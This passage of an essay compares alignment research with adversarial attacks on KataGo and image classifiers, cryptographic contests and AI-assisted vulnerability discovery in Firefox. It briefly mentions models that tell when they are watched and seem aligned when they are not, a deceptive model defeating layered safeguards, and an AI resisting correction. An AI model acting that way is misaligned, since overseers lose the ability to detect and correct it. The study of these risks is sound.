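Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which is roughly what we would expect from the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The "gift" attack exploited a separate flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and an obscure rule then stops it from recovering.

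A person who has seen one of these rings knows to watch for the others, and Tseng and colleagues say that even a beginner can learn the defence easily. KataGo had to learn them almost case by case. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings can differ in an enormous number of ways and seldom occur in KataGo's practice games. An attacker will probably find and exploit one or two of the resulting flaws without discovering the many others. If that's right, the number of known ring attacks depends mostly on how many attackers people have trained, and is weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

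The flaw has persisted. In 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of alternative versions of the program, still described Go neural networks as weak when very large groups of stones are in danger.

### The cost of finding an attack

The defences did make some attacks need more computing power, which may be a better sign of progress than a falling number of breaks. After nine rounds of training, the outside attacker needed about four times as much computing power to beat a defender that searched four times as many positions. Its win rate then levelled off at 4% against a defender with 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that strength. But against a defender with only 256 visits, the outside attacker passed a 60% win rate sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. The protection therefore came largely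 from a combination of training and extra search. The last attacker in the series also overcame much of this protection, with 26% of the computing power used to train the defender.

Tseng and colleagues think complete protection may still be possible, because KataGo quickly learned to resist any attack that stayed the same. In their nine rounds of attack and defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. If finding attacks took less computing power, defenders could train against many more of them.

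Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but AI agents have since begun to carry them out. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers when given the code. One agent broke 13% of the real defences and 75% of simplified ones written as exercises. Another, based on a stronger model, broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of the simplified ones. Today's agents could probably break many more. Researchers can also use these agents to test their own defences before publishing. Such testing might have exposed flaws in many of the defences that failed in 2020, since breaking those took no new techniques.

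## How cryptography tests new schemes

Image-recognition researchers learned around 2017 that they couldn't rely on inventors to test their own defences. Cryptographers had learned the same thing much earlier, and have made attacks by outsiders part of how they choose new schemes.

Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that an attacker knows everything about a scheme except the secret key. Designers can therefore publish every detail and invite people to attack the scheme. They also state how much work an attack should take. For example, a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so someone who can only guess will need about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. Cryptographers usually call a scheme broken if anyone finds an attack that takes clearly less work than the designers claimed, even if it is still far from practical. This standard lets them drop a weak design long before a criminal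 could exploit it.

### Public competitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses many of its standards through open contests. In 1997 it asked for a new cipher to replace an ageing national standard. Teams submitted 15 designs and spent the next few years attacking one another's work. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

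NIST began a larger contest in 2016. A big enough quantum computer could break the methods that most websites use to agree on secret keys, so NIST asked for *post-quantum* schemes, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Each team submitted a full description, working code and an estimate of the computing resources the best known attacks would need. Anyone could then look for better attacks. Teams withdrew or repaired schemes that failed, and NIST reduced the number of candidates after each round. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017), a page it still updates, lists six public conferences on the contest between 2018 and 2025. NIST (2024) finalized the first three standards more than seven years after it called for entries.

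The people best able to attack a scheme had often entered their own in the contest, so they gained when a competitor failed. A good break can also make a young researcher's career, and some breaks earn money. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a deliberately weakened version of one candidate.

### Proofs that rest on a hard problem

Cryptographers also try to prove that their schemes are secure, which requires an exact definition of security. One standard definition describes a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one of them and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

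|Pr(the guess is right) − ½| ≤ ε

where ε is a tiny number. In other words, nobody can do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical public-key scheme is secure. Cryptographers instead prove a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. In a simple example, which Michael Rabin published in 1979, the recipient multiplies two secret primes, such as 7 and 11, and publishes the product, 77. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77.

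Suppose you had a machine that could undo this. You could pick 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and give the machine 23. It might return 45, whose square also leaves 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. The machine might instead return 10 or its negative, which wouldn't help, but you would succeed about half the time and could try again with another number. So breaking the scheme completely is as hard as factoring the published number.

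A reduction lets researchers concentrate their attacks on the few problems on which many schemes depend, instead of studying each scheme separately. But one of those problems may turn out to be easy, and the definition of security may leave out something that real attackers can do.

### How many candidates failed

NIST accepted 69 submissions into the first round of the post-quantum contest. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who was also a contestant, counted 33 of them (48%) as broken by 2023. He treated a submission as broken if known attacks made its smallest version easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key.

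Attackers broke 21 of the 69 schemes during the first round, which lasted just over a year. By 2023 they had broken 12 of the remaining 48, or roughly 6% a year. The rate fell sharply, as one would hope if the contest was removing weak designs, but a quarter of the schemes that survived the first round still failed later.

NIST did not obviously pick the safer schemes. Of the submissions it chose for the second round, 36% were broken by 2023, a higher rate than among all those still unbroken after the first round. NIST may have favoured riskier designs that were fast and compact. Attackers also had more reason to keep studying schemes still under consideration, so some rejected schemes may look secure only because people stopped studying them.

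### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the late failures came in 2022. One was Rainbow, a scheme for signing digital messages that dated from 2005 and that NIST had made one of three finalists for signatures. In February, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover the secret key of one proposed version in an average of 53 hours.

Rainbow arranges the secret equations of an older scheme, called oil and vinegar, in layers to make keys and signatures smaller. Beullens used the relationship between the layers to reduce the attack to a much smaller problem. The attack does not break the older scheme, which has no such layers.

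SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, based on an idea from 2011. Its security depended on how hard it was to find a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves. For the method to work, users had to publish where their secret map sent a few particular points. Researchers had known since 2017 that this extra information was enough to break some lopsided variants, but nobody knew how to use it against SIKE.

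On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into the contest's fourth round. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Their new idea was to apply a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani about joining two curves into a more complicated object. The theorem was older than SIKE, but few cryptographers knew that branch of mathematics.

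SIKE's reduction did not protect it, because it relied on the version of the problem that included the extra points, and that version turned out to be easy. The problem still appears to be hard without those points, and newer schemes use it in that form. An optimist can say that both breaks showed exactly which part to remove, while a pessimist can say that experts used the wrong tools and so missed, for 11 years, a flaw that took an hour to exploit.

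### A cipher that has lasted

AES has a much better record. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. By 2000 they could break seven rounds with less work than trying every key. That attack now takes much less work, but 26 years later the best attacks on reduced versions still reach only seven rounds. The best known attacks on all ten rounds, which date from 2011 onwards, reduce the work of trying every key by a factor of only about four.

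Attackers keep trying to break AES because it protects a large share of the world's data, and they still publish small improvements to their attacks. Some of their results are less reassuring. In 2009 researchers found a much faster attack on the version with 256-bit keys, but it requires data encrypted under several keys related in a particular way, and well-designed software avoids using such keys.

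The larger failures were outside the mathematics, in the programs that ran the cipher, which the contest had tested far less thoroughly than the cipher itself. During the contest, NIST's assessors accepted that a common way of programming the cipher, using lookup tables, didn't leak information through its running time. They were wrong, and the mistake still causes security problems.

### What AI found in 2026

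In 2026 the attackers' abilities improved suddenly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One, on AES with a reduced number of rounds, reduced the work required for the existing seven-round attack by a constant factor but did not extend to eight rounds.

The other was on HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST contest. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model developed and checked the result in about 60 hours, and gives these estimates of the work needed to recover a key.

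| Version of HAWK | Earlier estimate | New estimate | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 10³² times |

The two larger versions remained impractical to attack, but attacking them now took far less computation than the designers had estimated. According to the security company Qtonic Quantum, the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public. They had known about the attack since June. Researchers had been able to test HAWK for weaknesses since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review.

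On 30 November Anthropic published results on the lattice problems behind most of the new standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The best-known of these problems, *learning with errors*, gives an attacker a table of numbers *A* and a list *b*, where

*b* = *A* · *s* + *e* (mod *q*)

The attacker has to find the secret *s*. School algebra would be enough without the small random errors *e*, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them. To keep keys short, the standards use tables with a repeating pattern, which cryptographers call structured lattices.

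As Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one of Anthropic's four papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack needs a large quantum computer and works on certain structured lattices. The amount of computation it requires grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each repeating block. With all constants left out, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise *n* to the power log₂ *n* from 2⁶⁴ to only 2⁸¹, while 2*ⁿ* would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

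However, the constants are enormous. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two current lattice standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far out of reach. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and add more blocks for more security, so the new attack's advantage doesn't apply to them in the way the formula might suggest. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also concludes that the attack will probably improve soon, and that nobody yet knows whether the improvements will reach practical systems.

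Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG counted the unstructured lattice result, together with the supporting proofs, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. It asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, which would make a failed search much more informative. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organizations to adopt them faster.

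So far the stronger search has eliminated a recent candidate and changed what cryptographers believe about structured lattices at very large sizes, but it hasn't broken full AES or the lattice standards. In Rainbow, SIKE and structured lattices, attackers exploited something the designers had added to a harder problem to make it practical. Rainbow's layers and the lattices' repeating blocks saved space, and SIKE's extra points made it usable.

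That tally may already be out of date. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies have privately told the US government about other discoveries, which affect cryptography now in use. Officials said these pose no "immediate and widespread threat". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects speculation about what they are. One cryptographer inferred from the government's advice that somebody may have found an attack on a widely used family of elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Another heard from a source that one of those curves, P-256, was broken, at least in the cryptographers' sense. Nobody has confirmed either account. Experts have studied elliptic-curve cryptography since 1985, so a serious break would be much stronger evidence than HAWK that a scheme can survive years of study and still be insecure.

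### Dai and Christiano on the analogy

Christiano cited cryptography as a precedent in his 2021 essay on research methods. He wrote that early cryptographers worked by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. He hoped alignment research could develop the same way.

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used encryption library, asked in the comments why the analogy didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Dai pointed to systems that had failed despite security proofs, and asked what Christiano would do if researchers could never be very confident in the definitions, assumptions and proofs behind an alignment scheme.

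Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But he thought most failures of real systems weren't surprising. Theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't rule out, and he expected he could do so himself for almost any system in use, but engineers don't give those attacks much priority. On this view, alignment researchers who took seriously every failure they could describe would catch most of the problems in advance.

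Christiano suggested SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, as a test. He guessed that the gaps in its published security model would be fairly obvious, and that the model's authors knew of attacks it didn't cover. In 2009 researchers recovered small pieces of text from SSH connections, using a weakness that also affected a variant with a security proof. The proof assumed that each message arrived whole, but the real program began acting on a message before all of it had arrived. This history can support either side, because the gap is easy to describe, as Christiano would expect, but it had stayed open for years.

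Rainbow and SIKE were broken a year after this exchange, and these breaks are harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. Theorists had noticed that SIKE's extra points might be dangerous, but they knew of no plausible way for an attacker to use them against the real scheme. Researchers who followed Christiano's proposal to stop when they can't think of a failure story could have stopped at that point.

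Christiano's other reply was that the two problems may not be alike, because a cryptographer has to resist enemies who already exist, while an alignment researcher is mainly trying to avoid creating one. It isn't clear that this second contest would have the same outcome. If training could reliably produce a system that never looks for loopholes, it would not need to withstand a determined search for them.

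Other differences between cryptography and alignment favour Dai's view. A cryptographer can state in one line what counts as a break, and can check a claimed break by running it. In an earlier discussion with Christiano, Dai granted that some ideas that seem hopeless do work after a lot of effort, as public-key cryptography did. But Dai expected the definitions in alignment to be many times harder to get right, and thought this would keep people from reaching the same confidence. Fewer people also have a reason to attack alignment proposals. ARC's prizes mostly rewarded new proposals, and Dai once worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than a rival one only because fewer people had criticized it.

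Cryptographers can also usually recover from a failure. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone depended on it, and CIRG advises engineers to build systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly. Some losses are still permanent, because an enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a better attack exists. An AI capable enough to resist correction could also make its designers' first serious mistake permanent. Christiano said that before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs where possible, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and tests under training conditions as bad as researchers could devise.

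CIRG also recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Alignment researchers can also layer safeguards, but they can be less sure that the layers will fail independently, since a model that has learned to deceive its overseers might defeat several at once.

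## The discovery of flaws in software

Cryptographers have only a few dozen broken schemes to count, but software developers have recorded many thousands of flaws, often with the date each was found. Statisticians have used such records since the 1970s to estimate how many flaws a program still contains. Anyone who hopes that alignment proposals are converging would like to estimate how many flaws remain in them.

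### Estimating how many flaws remain

A *reliability growth model* is a formula for how discoveries slow down as people test and repair a program. One of the best known comes from Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto, who assumed that all the flaws are equally easy to find:

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − *e*⁻ᵇᵗ)

Here *m*(*t*) is the number of flaws testers are expected to have found by time *t*, *a* is the number in the program at the start, and *b* measures how easily testers find each one. Testers find the same proportion of the remaining flaws each week, so the number they find each week falls towards zero.

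Suppose testers find 60 flaws in the first ten weeks and 30 in the next ten. Discoveries have halved, so the model predicts 15 in the following ten weeks, then 7 or 8, and so on. The whole series adds up to 120. The testers have found 90, so about 30 remain.

### Why large programs improve slowly

Real flaws aren't equally easy to find. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, gave each flaw its own probability *E* of showing up in a random test. The chance that it survives *t* tests is then *e*⁻ᴱᵗ, which soon becomes tiny for a single flaw. But records of failures in IBM's mainframe software had shown that the failure rate of a large system falls much more slowly, roughly as

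*k*/*t*

where *k* is a constant. Brady and colleagues proved that this is what happens when a program has many flaws of very different sizes.

Suppose one program has a single flaw that shows up in 1 test in 10. Another has that flaw, a second that shows up in 1 test in 100, a third that shows up in 1 test in 1,000, and so on down to very rare ones. The table gives the expected failures per test for each program after testers have run a given number of tests and repaired the flaws they found.

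| Tests so far | Program with one flaw | Program with flaws of every size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.047% |

After 1,000 tests, the testers have almost certainly found the two most common flaws in the second program, and most of the remaining risk comes from the flaw that appears in 1 test in 1,000. Making the program ten times as reliable always takes about ten times as much testing. Engineers already had a rule of thumb that software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

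Brady and colleagues call their result a version of Murphy's law, because testing removes only the minimum number of flaws needed for the program to pass the tests. All flaws outside the tested area remain. In their experience, a debugging team improves a program rapidly, reaches the point of diminishing returns, and hands it to another tester, who quickly finds several important bugs. The first team's results were little help in predicting how the program would do with a different tester. They therefore recommend that different testers work at the same time instead of one after another.

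### Does software get safer with age?

Early evidence on security flaws was discouraging. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If they did, fixing those flaws had done little to improve the software.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the version that introduced it, and found that 87 were already present in the first version they studied. They counted only those 87, so flaws in newer code could not hide any improvement in the old code.

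Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, so this code was probably getting safer. But progress was slow. Half of the reported old flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years, and 61% of the code in the last version hadn't changed since the first.

From those two numbers, the Goel–Okumoto formula gives a total of about 112 old flaws, with 26 still to find. But exponential models like this one didn't fit Ozment and Schechter's data. Of the seven models they tried, only a logarithmic one fit. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls roughly as 1/*t*, much as Brady and colleagues would predict. The model's estimate was that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which leaves about 42.

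The two kinds of model differ even more in their predictions. The logarithmic model estimated that the discovery rate had fallen from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42. The rate would halve again in about seven more years if the decline were exponential, but would take about 14 if it were logarithmic. A few years of data can look much the same under either model, so a prediction of when the flaws will run out depends a good deal on which one is used.

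A longer study supports the main finding. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and estimated that the number of remaining vulnerabilities was falling in both. They also concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

None of these counts separates how hard flaws are to find from how much effort people put into finding them. Ozment and Schechter wanted to adjust for search effort but couldn't, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were. This may be a large omission. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that circumstances outside a program affect the rate of discovery much more than the program's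 quality does. In *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people find more flaws, or only that fixing more flaws takes more people.

Steve Christey, who worked on a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, had a different way to judge a program. *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (Christey, 2006), a message to a security mailing list, proposed asking how thoroughly people had examined the program, who those people were, and how complex its newest flaws were. The email program Sendmail had a long record of bugs, but its recent ones were complex and hard to spot. Christey's proposal resembles Demski's suggestion that purely technical objections are a sign of progress, but usefully adds that somebody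 should check who has been objecting.

### The cost of the next flaw

Computers make search effort easier to measure. In *fuzzing*, one program feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to another and watches for crashes. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines for years and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) used almost 300 open-source programs to study how adding machines affects the search for bugs. Twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. In one set of tests on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 32 times as many machines found only about four more of the vulnerabilities.

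They give a hypothetical case in which Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. Google rents 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. To find another five in a month, an attacker using the same method would need about 250 million machines. The example with flaws of every size follows the same pattern, with each tenfold increase in testing turning up about one more flaw.

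The number of bugs found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, and this relationship explained more than 97% of the variation in the tests on known vulnerabilities. Böhme and Falk simulated the larger fleets by compressing the time scale of records from ordinary runs, which assumes that the extra machines share discoveries instantly. Real fleets would therefore need more machines to find the same number of bugs.

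This is partly good news for a defender, since the next flaw is as hard for an attacker to find as for anyone else. But the law applies only to a searcher who keeps using the same method.

### A new kind of searcher in 2026

Firefox had been through years of fuzzing, and its developers also paid outsiders to report flaws. Throughout 2025 they shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The number rose to 60–70 a month in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April.

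The increase came from using AI models to search for flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped find 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. At the 2025 rate, 271 fixes would have taken about 11 months. Mozilla credits both the models and better methods of directing them, so the difference between the two counts can't be attributed to the model alone.

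One of the flaws had been in Firefox for 15 years and depended on an intricate combination of events in distant parts of the browser. Another was 20 years old. A third could be triggered by a tiny test page, yet fuzzers had missed it for years. Firefox contained hundreds of other flaws, even though the obscurity of the first would have suggested, by Christey's standard, that the program was well tested.

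Most of these flaws were real and non-trivial. Mozilla's system writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, which filters out false alarms. Of the 271 flaws, 180 were of a kind that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger. A single flaw usually isn't enough to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of protection.

PC Gamer mentions reports that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. In *Stronger with every update* (2026), Google's Chrome team describes how it now uses AI to find, sort and repair flaws. It fixed a record 429 in June. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that, in a Google analysis, flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

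The first example shows what went wrong with the older curves. The testers found 60 flaws and then 30, and estimated that 30 remained. Suppose the program also contained 300 flaws that their methods had almost no chance of finding. For those flaws *b* is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the curve, and the testers would see the same numbers and make the same estimate. In practice, then, *a* includes only the flaws that the people and tools used so far could find. A different searcher starts a new curve, as also happened with structured lattices.

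Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Its main evidence is that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the AI found. Developers design a browser in separate parts so that people can understand it, which should limit how strange its flaws can be. If that is right, defenders were limited before 2026 by a shortage of expert time, which AI has removed.

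That conclusion may be right about Firefox, but the evidence comes from a system that keeps only the flaws it can reproduce in a test, and such a system is better at recognizing familiar kinds of failure than unfamiliar ones. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws might become more complex at least as fast as the ability to find them improves.

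Later figures don't yet show that undiscovered bugs are running out. In May, Mozilla said it hadn't found all the hidden bugs. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported another 81 found by a different company's model. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counted 167 security fixes in October's release.

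The numbers 271 and 167 aren't comparable, so they don't establish a decline. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has begun to publish a separate notice for each flaw of a kind it used to group together, and has released new versions more often since September. They warn against using counts of published vulnerabilities alone to measure security.

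### Faults that repairs introduce

The formulas so far assume that every repair works. Brady and colleagues mention an adjustment in which each flaw found reduces the total by only 0.85, because some repairs fail or cause new faults. If 100 repairs leave 15 flaws behind, repairing those leaves about two more, and the whole process takes about 118 repairs:

100 / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 118

At that rate, bad repairs add only modestly to the work. If each repair introduced one new flaw on average, the work would never end, however quickly people found the flaws. Patches for an alignment proposal must also introduce fewer than one new flaw each, on average, for the work to end, but nobody has measured how many a typical patch introduces.

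The 0.85 figure is old, and developers now use automatic tests that catch many new faults before release. But the number of repairs has grown greatly. If the same proportion applied to Firefox's 423 fixes in April, those fixes would leave or introduce about 63 flaws, more than twice as many as Mozilla usually fixed in a month in 2025.

Repairs also take time from other work. The Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) puts security fixes at 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. The head of Firefox was fairly optimistic and thought AI was moving fast enough for engineers to fix flaws before criminals used them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the large number of newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handled them badly.

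Even a correct repair can put users at risk for a while, because it shows where the flaw was and, at Mozilla, can become public before users receive it. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Shorter gaps between releases should reduce this risk, but they also leave less time to test each repair.

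Some repairs remove many flaws at once. Before 2026, several researchers had escaped one of Firefox's protective layers by tampering with objects that the browser's most trusted code relied on. Instead of blocking each route separately, Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. When its engineers later read the records of AI models' searches for flaws, they found that the models had tried this kind of escape many times and the new design had stopped them. Those failed attempts are better evidence of progress than a month without reported flaws would have been, because the records show that a capable searcher had looked in the right place.

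## What a steady rate of new objections shows

Alignment researchers rarely have records like Mozilla's of capable attackers failing to get past a repair. They have a growing list of objections and disagree about what its growth means. The table compares the five alignment cycles with the three from other fields.

| Case | Proposal | How people found breaks | Were later breaks new in kind? | State in late 2026 |
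|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden behaviours | Penalize each bad behaviour as it appears | Argument, then training experiments | Mostly not: models adapted the same tricks | Lists still fail in rich domains, but the best models cheat much less |
| Shutdown button | A formula for an agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown | Proofs and small examples | Some were, but the problem of successor agents kept returning | Every formula relies on an assumption that a real system might violate |
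| Everyone's idealized wishes | Combine people's wishes, later through bargaining delegates | One critic's arithmetic, after seven years | Each method favoured a different group, perhaps for one underlying reason | No version that critics accept, and few critics |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Train a reporter to say what an AI knows | Argument, mostly by ARC's own team | Some were, and they needed more and more assumptions | Unsolved, and ARC has moved to another question |
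| Debate | Reward AIs for winning arguments before a judge | Trials with people, proofs and training runs | Yes | Progress on obfuscated arguments, less on judges and training |
| Adversarial inputs | Classifiers that altered pictures can't fool | Adaptive attacks, mostly by outsiders | Often not: a fault from 2018 recurred in 2024 | One approach improved steadily, but the best score is about 75% |
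| Cryptography | Ciphers and signature schemes | Public contests, and recently AI | The decisive ones often were | AES has lasted, while many newer schemes have failed |
| Software | Successive repaired versions of a program | Testing, fuzzing and recently AI | Mostly familiar kinds that older tools had missed | A slow decline, then a surge of discoveries in 2026 |

Repeated breaks of the same kind suggest a common cause that the existing patches haven't removed. Removing it would fix many flaws at once. New kinds of break suggest that critics hadn't thought of every way a proposal could fail, and probably still haven't. Neither pattern shows how many flaws are left, and nobody recorded how hard people had searched for flaws in the alignment cycles.

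### Ten flaws or an endless supply

Suppose a proposal has ten flaws, and critics have a 20% chance of finding each one in a given year. They can expect to find two in the first year. If the designers repair the flaws found each year without causing new ones, critics can expect to find 1.6 of the remaining eight in the second year and 1.28 in the third, because fewer flaws are left to find.

A second proposal has an endless supply of flaws, so repairing some doesn't make the next one harder to find. Critics again find 2 in the first year, but then lose interest, and their search effort falls by 20% a year. They find 1.6 flaws in the second year and 1.28 in the third, the same as for the first proposal.

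Now let the search for the original ten flaws grow by 25% a year, with the chance of finding each flaw growing in proportion. The critics find 2, then 2 again (25% of eight), then about 1.9 (31% of six). The formula behind all these numbers is

*F* = *N* × *p* × *E*

where *F* is the expected number of finds in a year, *N* is the number of flaws left, *p* is the chance of finding each flaw with one unit of effort, and *E* is the amount of effort. For the endless supply, *N* × *p* never changes.

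| Flaws at the start | Search effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Constant | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 5.1 |
| 10 | Grows 25% a year | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Endless | Falls 20% a year | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | Endless |
| Endless | Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | Endless |

The first and third rows have identical counts, so someone who thought them equally likely at the start should still think so after three years. The second row looks almost as bad as the fourth, although its proposal has the fewest flaws left.

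Real counts would also vary by chance. With ten flaws and constant effort, the third year's count would be at least as high as the first year's about 45% of the time. Three years of small counts would therefore often not show a real decline, even if effort were known to be constant.

Attention to AI risk has grown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a post by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views. Most of those readers will never look for a flaw in an alignment proposal, but if even a few hundred do, the number of objections could rise even if no proposal had become worse.

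### Other reasons for the count to change

Critics can become more capable as well as more numerous. Suppose a new tool triples the chance of finding each of the original flaws in the third year, from 20% to 60%. The critics then find 3.8 flaws instead of 1.28, more than in any earlier year, and only 2.6 remain, the fewest so far. Something like this may have happened to Firefox in 2026, although a new tool can also reveal that there were far more than ten flaws to begin with.

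AI is also speeding up alignment research unevenly, because Anthropic gives its automated researchers only failures that a benchmark can measure. If these researchers fix most of those failures, the total number of objections might fall sharply even without progress on eliciting latent knowledge.

The calculations so far also assume that no new flaws appear, but they can appear as the systems that a proposal must make safe become more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that newer models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. Suppose a proposal has 10 flaws. Each year critics find 20% of them, designers repair those 2, and advances in AI add 2 more, so the total stays at 10. Critics then find 2 flaws every year, even though every repair works.

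If the critics became twice as good and found 40% of the flaws each year, the number of flaws at the start of each year would settle at five. They would still find two a year, since 40% of five is two. In the long run, the number found each year in this example depends only on how fast new flaws arrive, so we can't use it to tell whether each year starts with ten flaws or five.

Greater capability can also make flaws harder to see. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so good at telling when people are watching that new experiments will reveal almost nothing about how the models would behave unconstrained. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", the researcher writes. If so, *p* would fall while *N* stayed the same or grew, and the record would look like convergence.

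Some objections apply only to a patch. The objection to a mistaken definition in the proof about prover-estimator debate was one, since the team could replace the definition and keep the idea. If each patch brings half a new flaw on average, a proposal with ten original flaws will attract 20 objections before the work is finished, and half of them will concern patches. A long list may therefore partly reflect how often the designers have answered their critics. But an objection to a patch can also repeat an earlier one, as happened when successive shutdown designs failed to control the new agents that an AI built. One way to check is to ask whether the objection would disappear if the designers removed the patch.

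Duplicates are hard to remove from a count of new objections because people may not agree on whether two objections are the same. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah wrote that Christiano's later account of "inaccessible information" was mostly a clearer and more general version of an objection about translation that people had raised in about 2016. Wei Dai, who had written about translation that year, wasn't sure how closely the two were connected.

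A simple count also gives every objection the same weight. In a count of attacks, one that is slightly faster than brute force against full AES counts as much as the one that broke SIKE.

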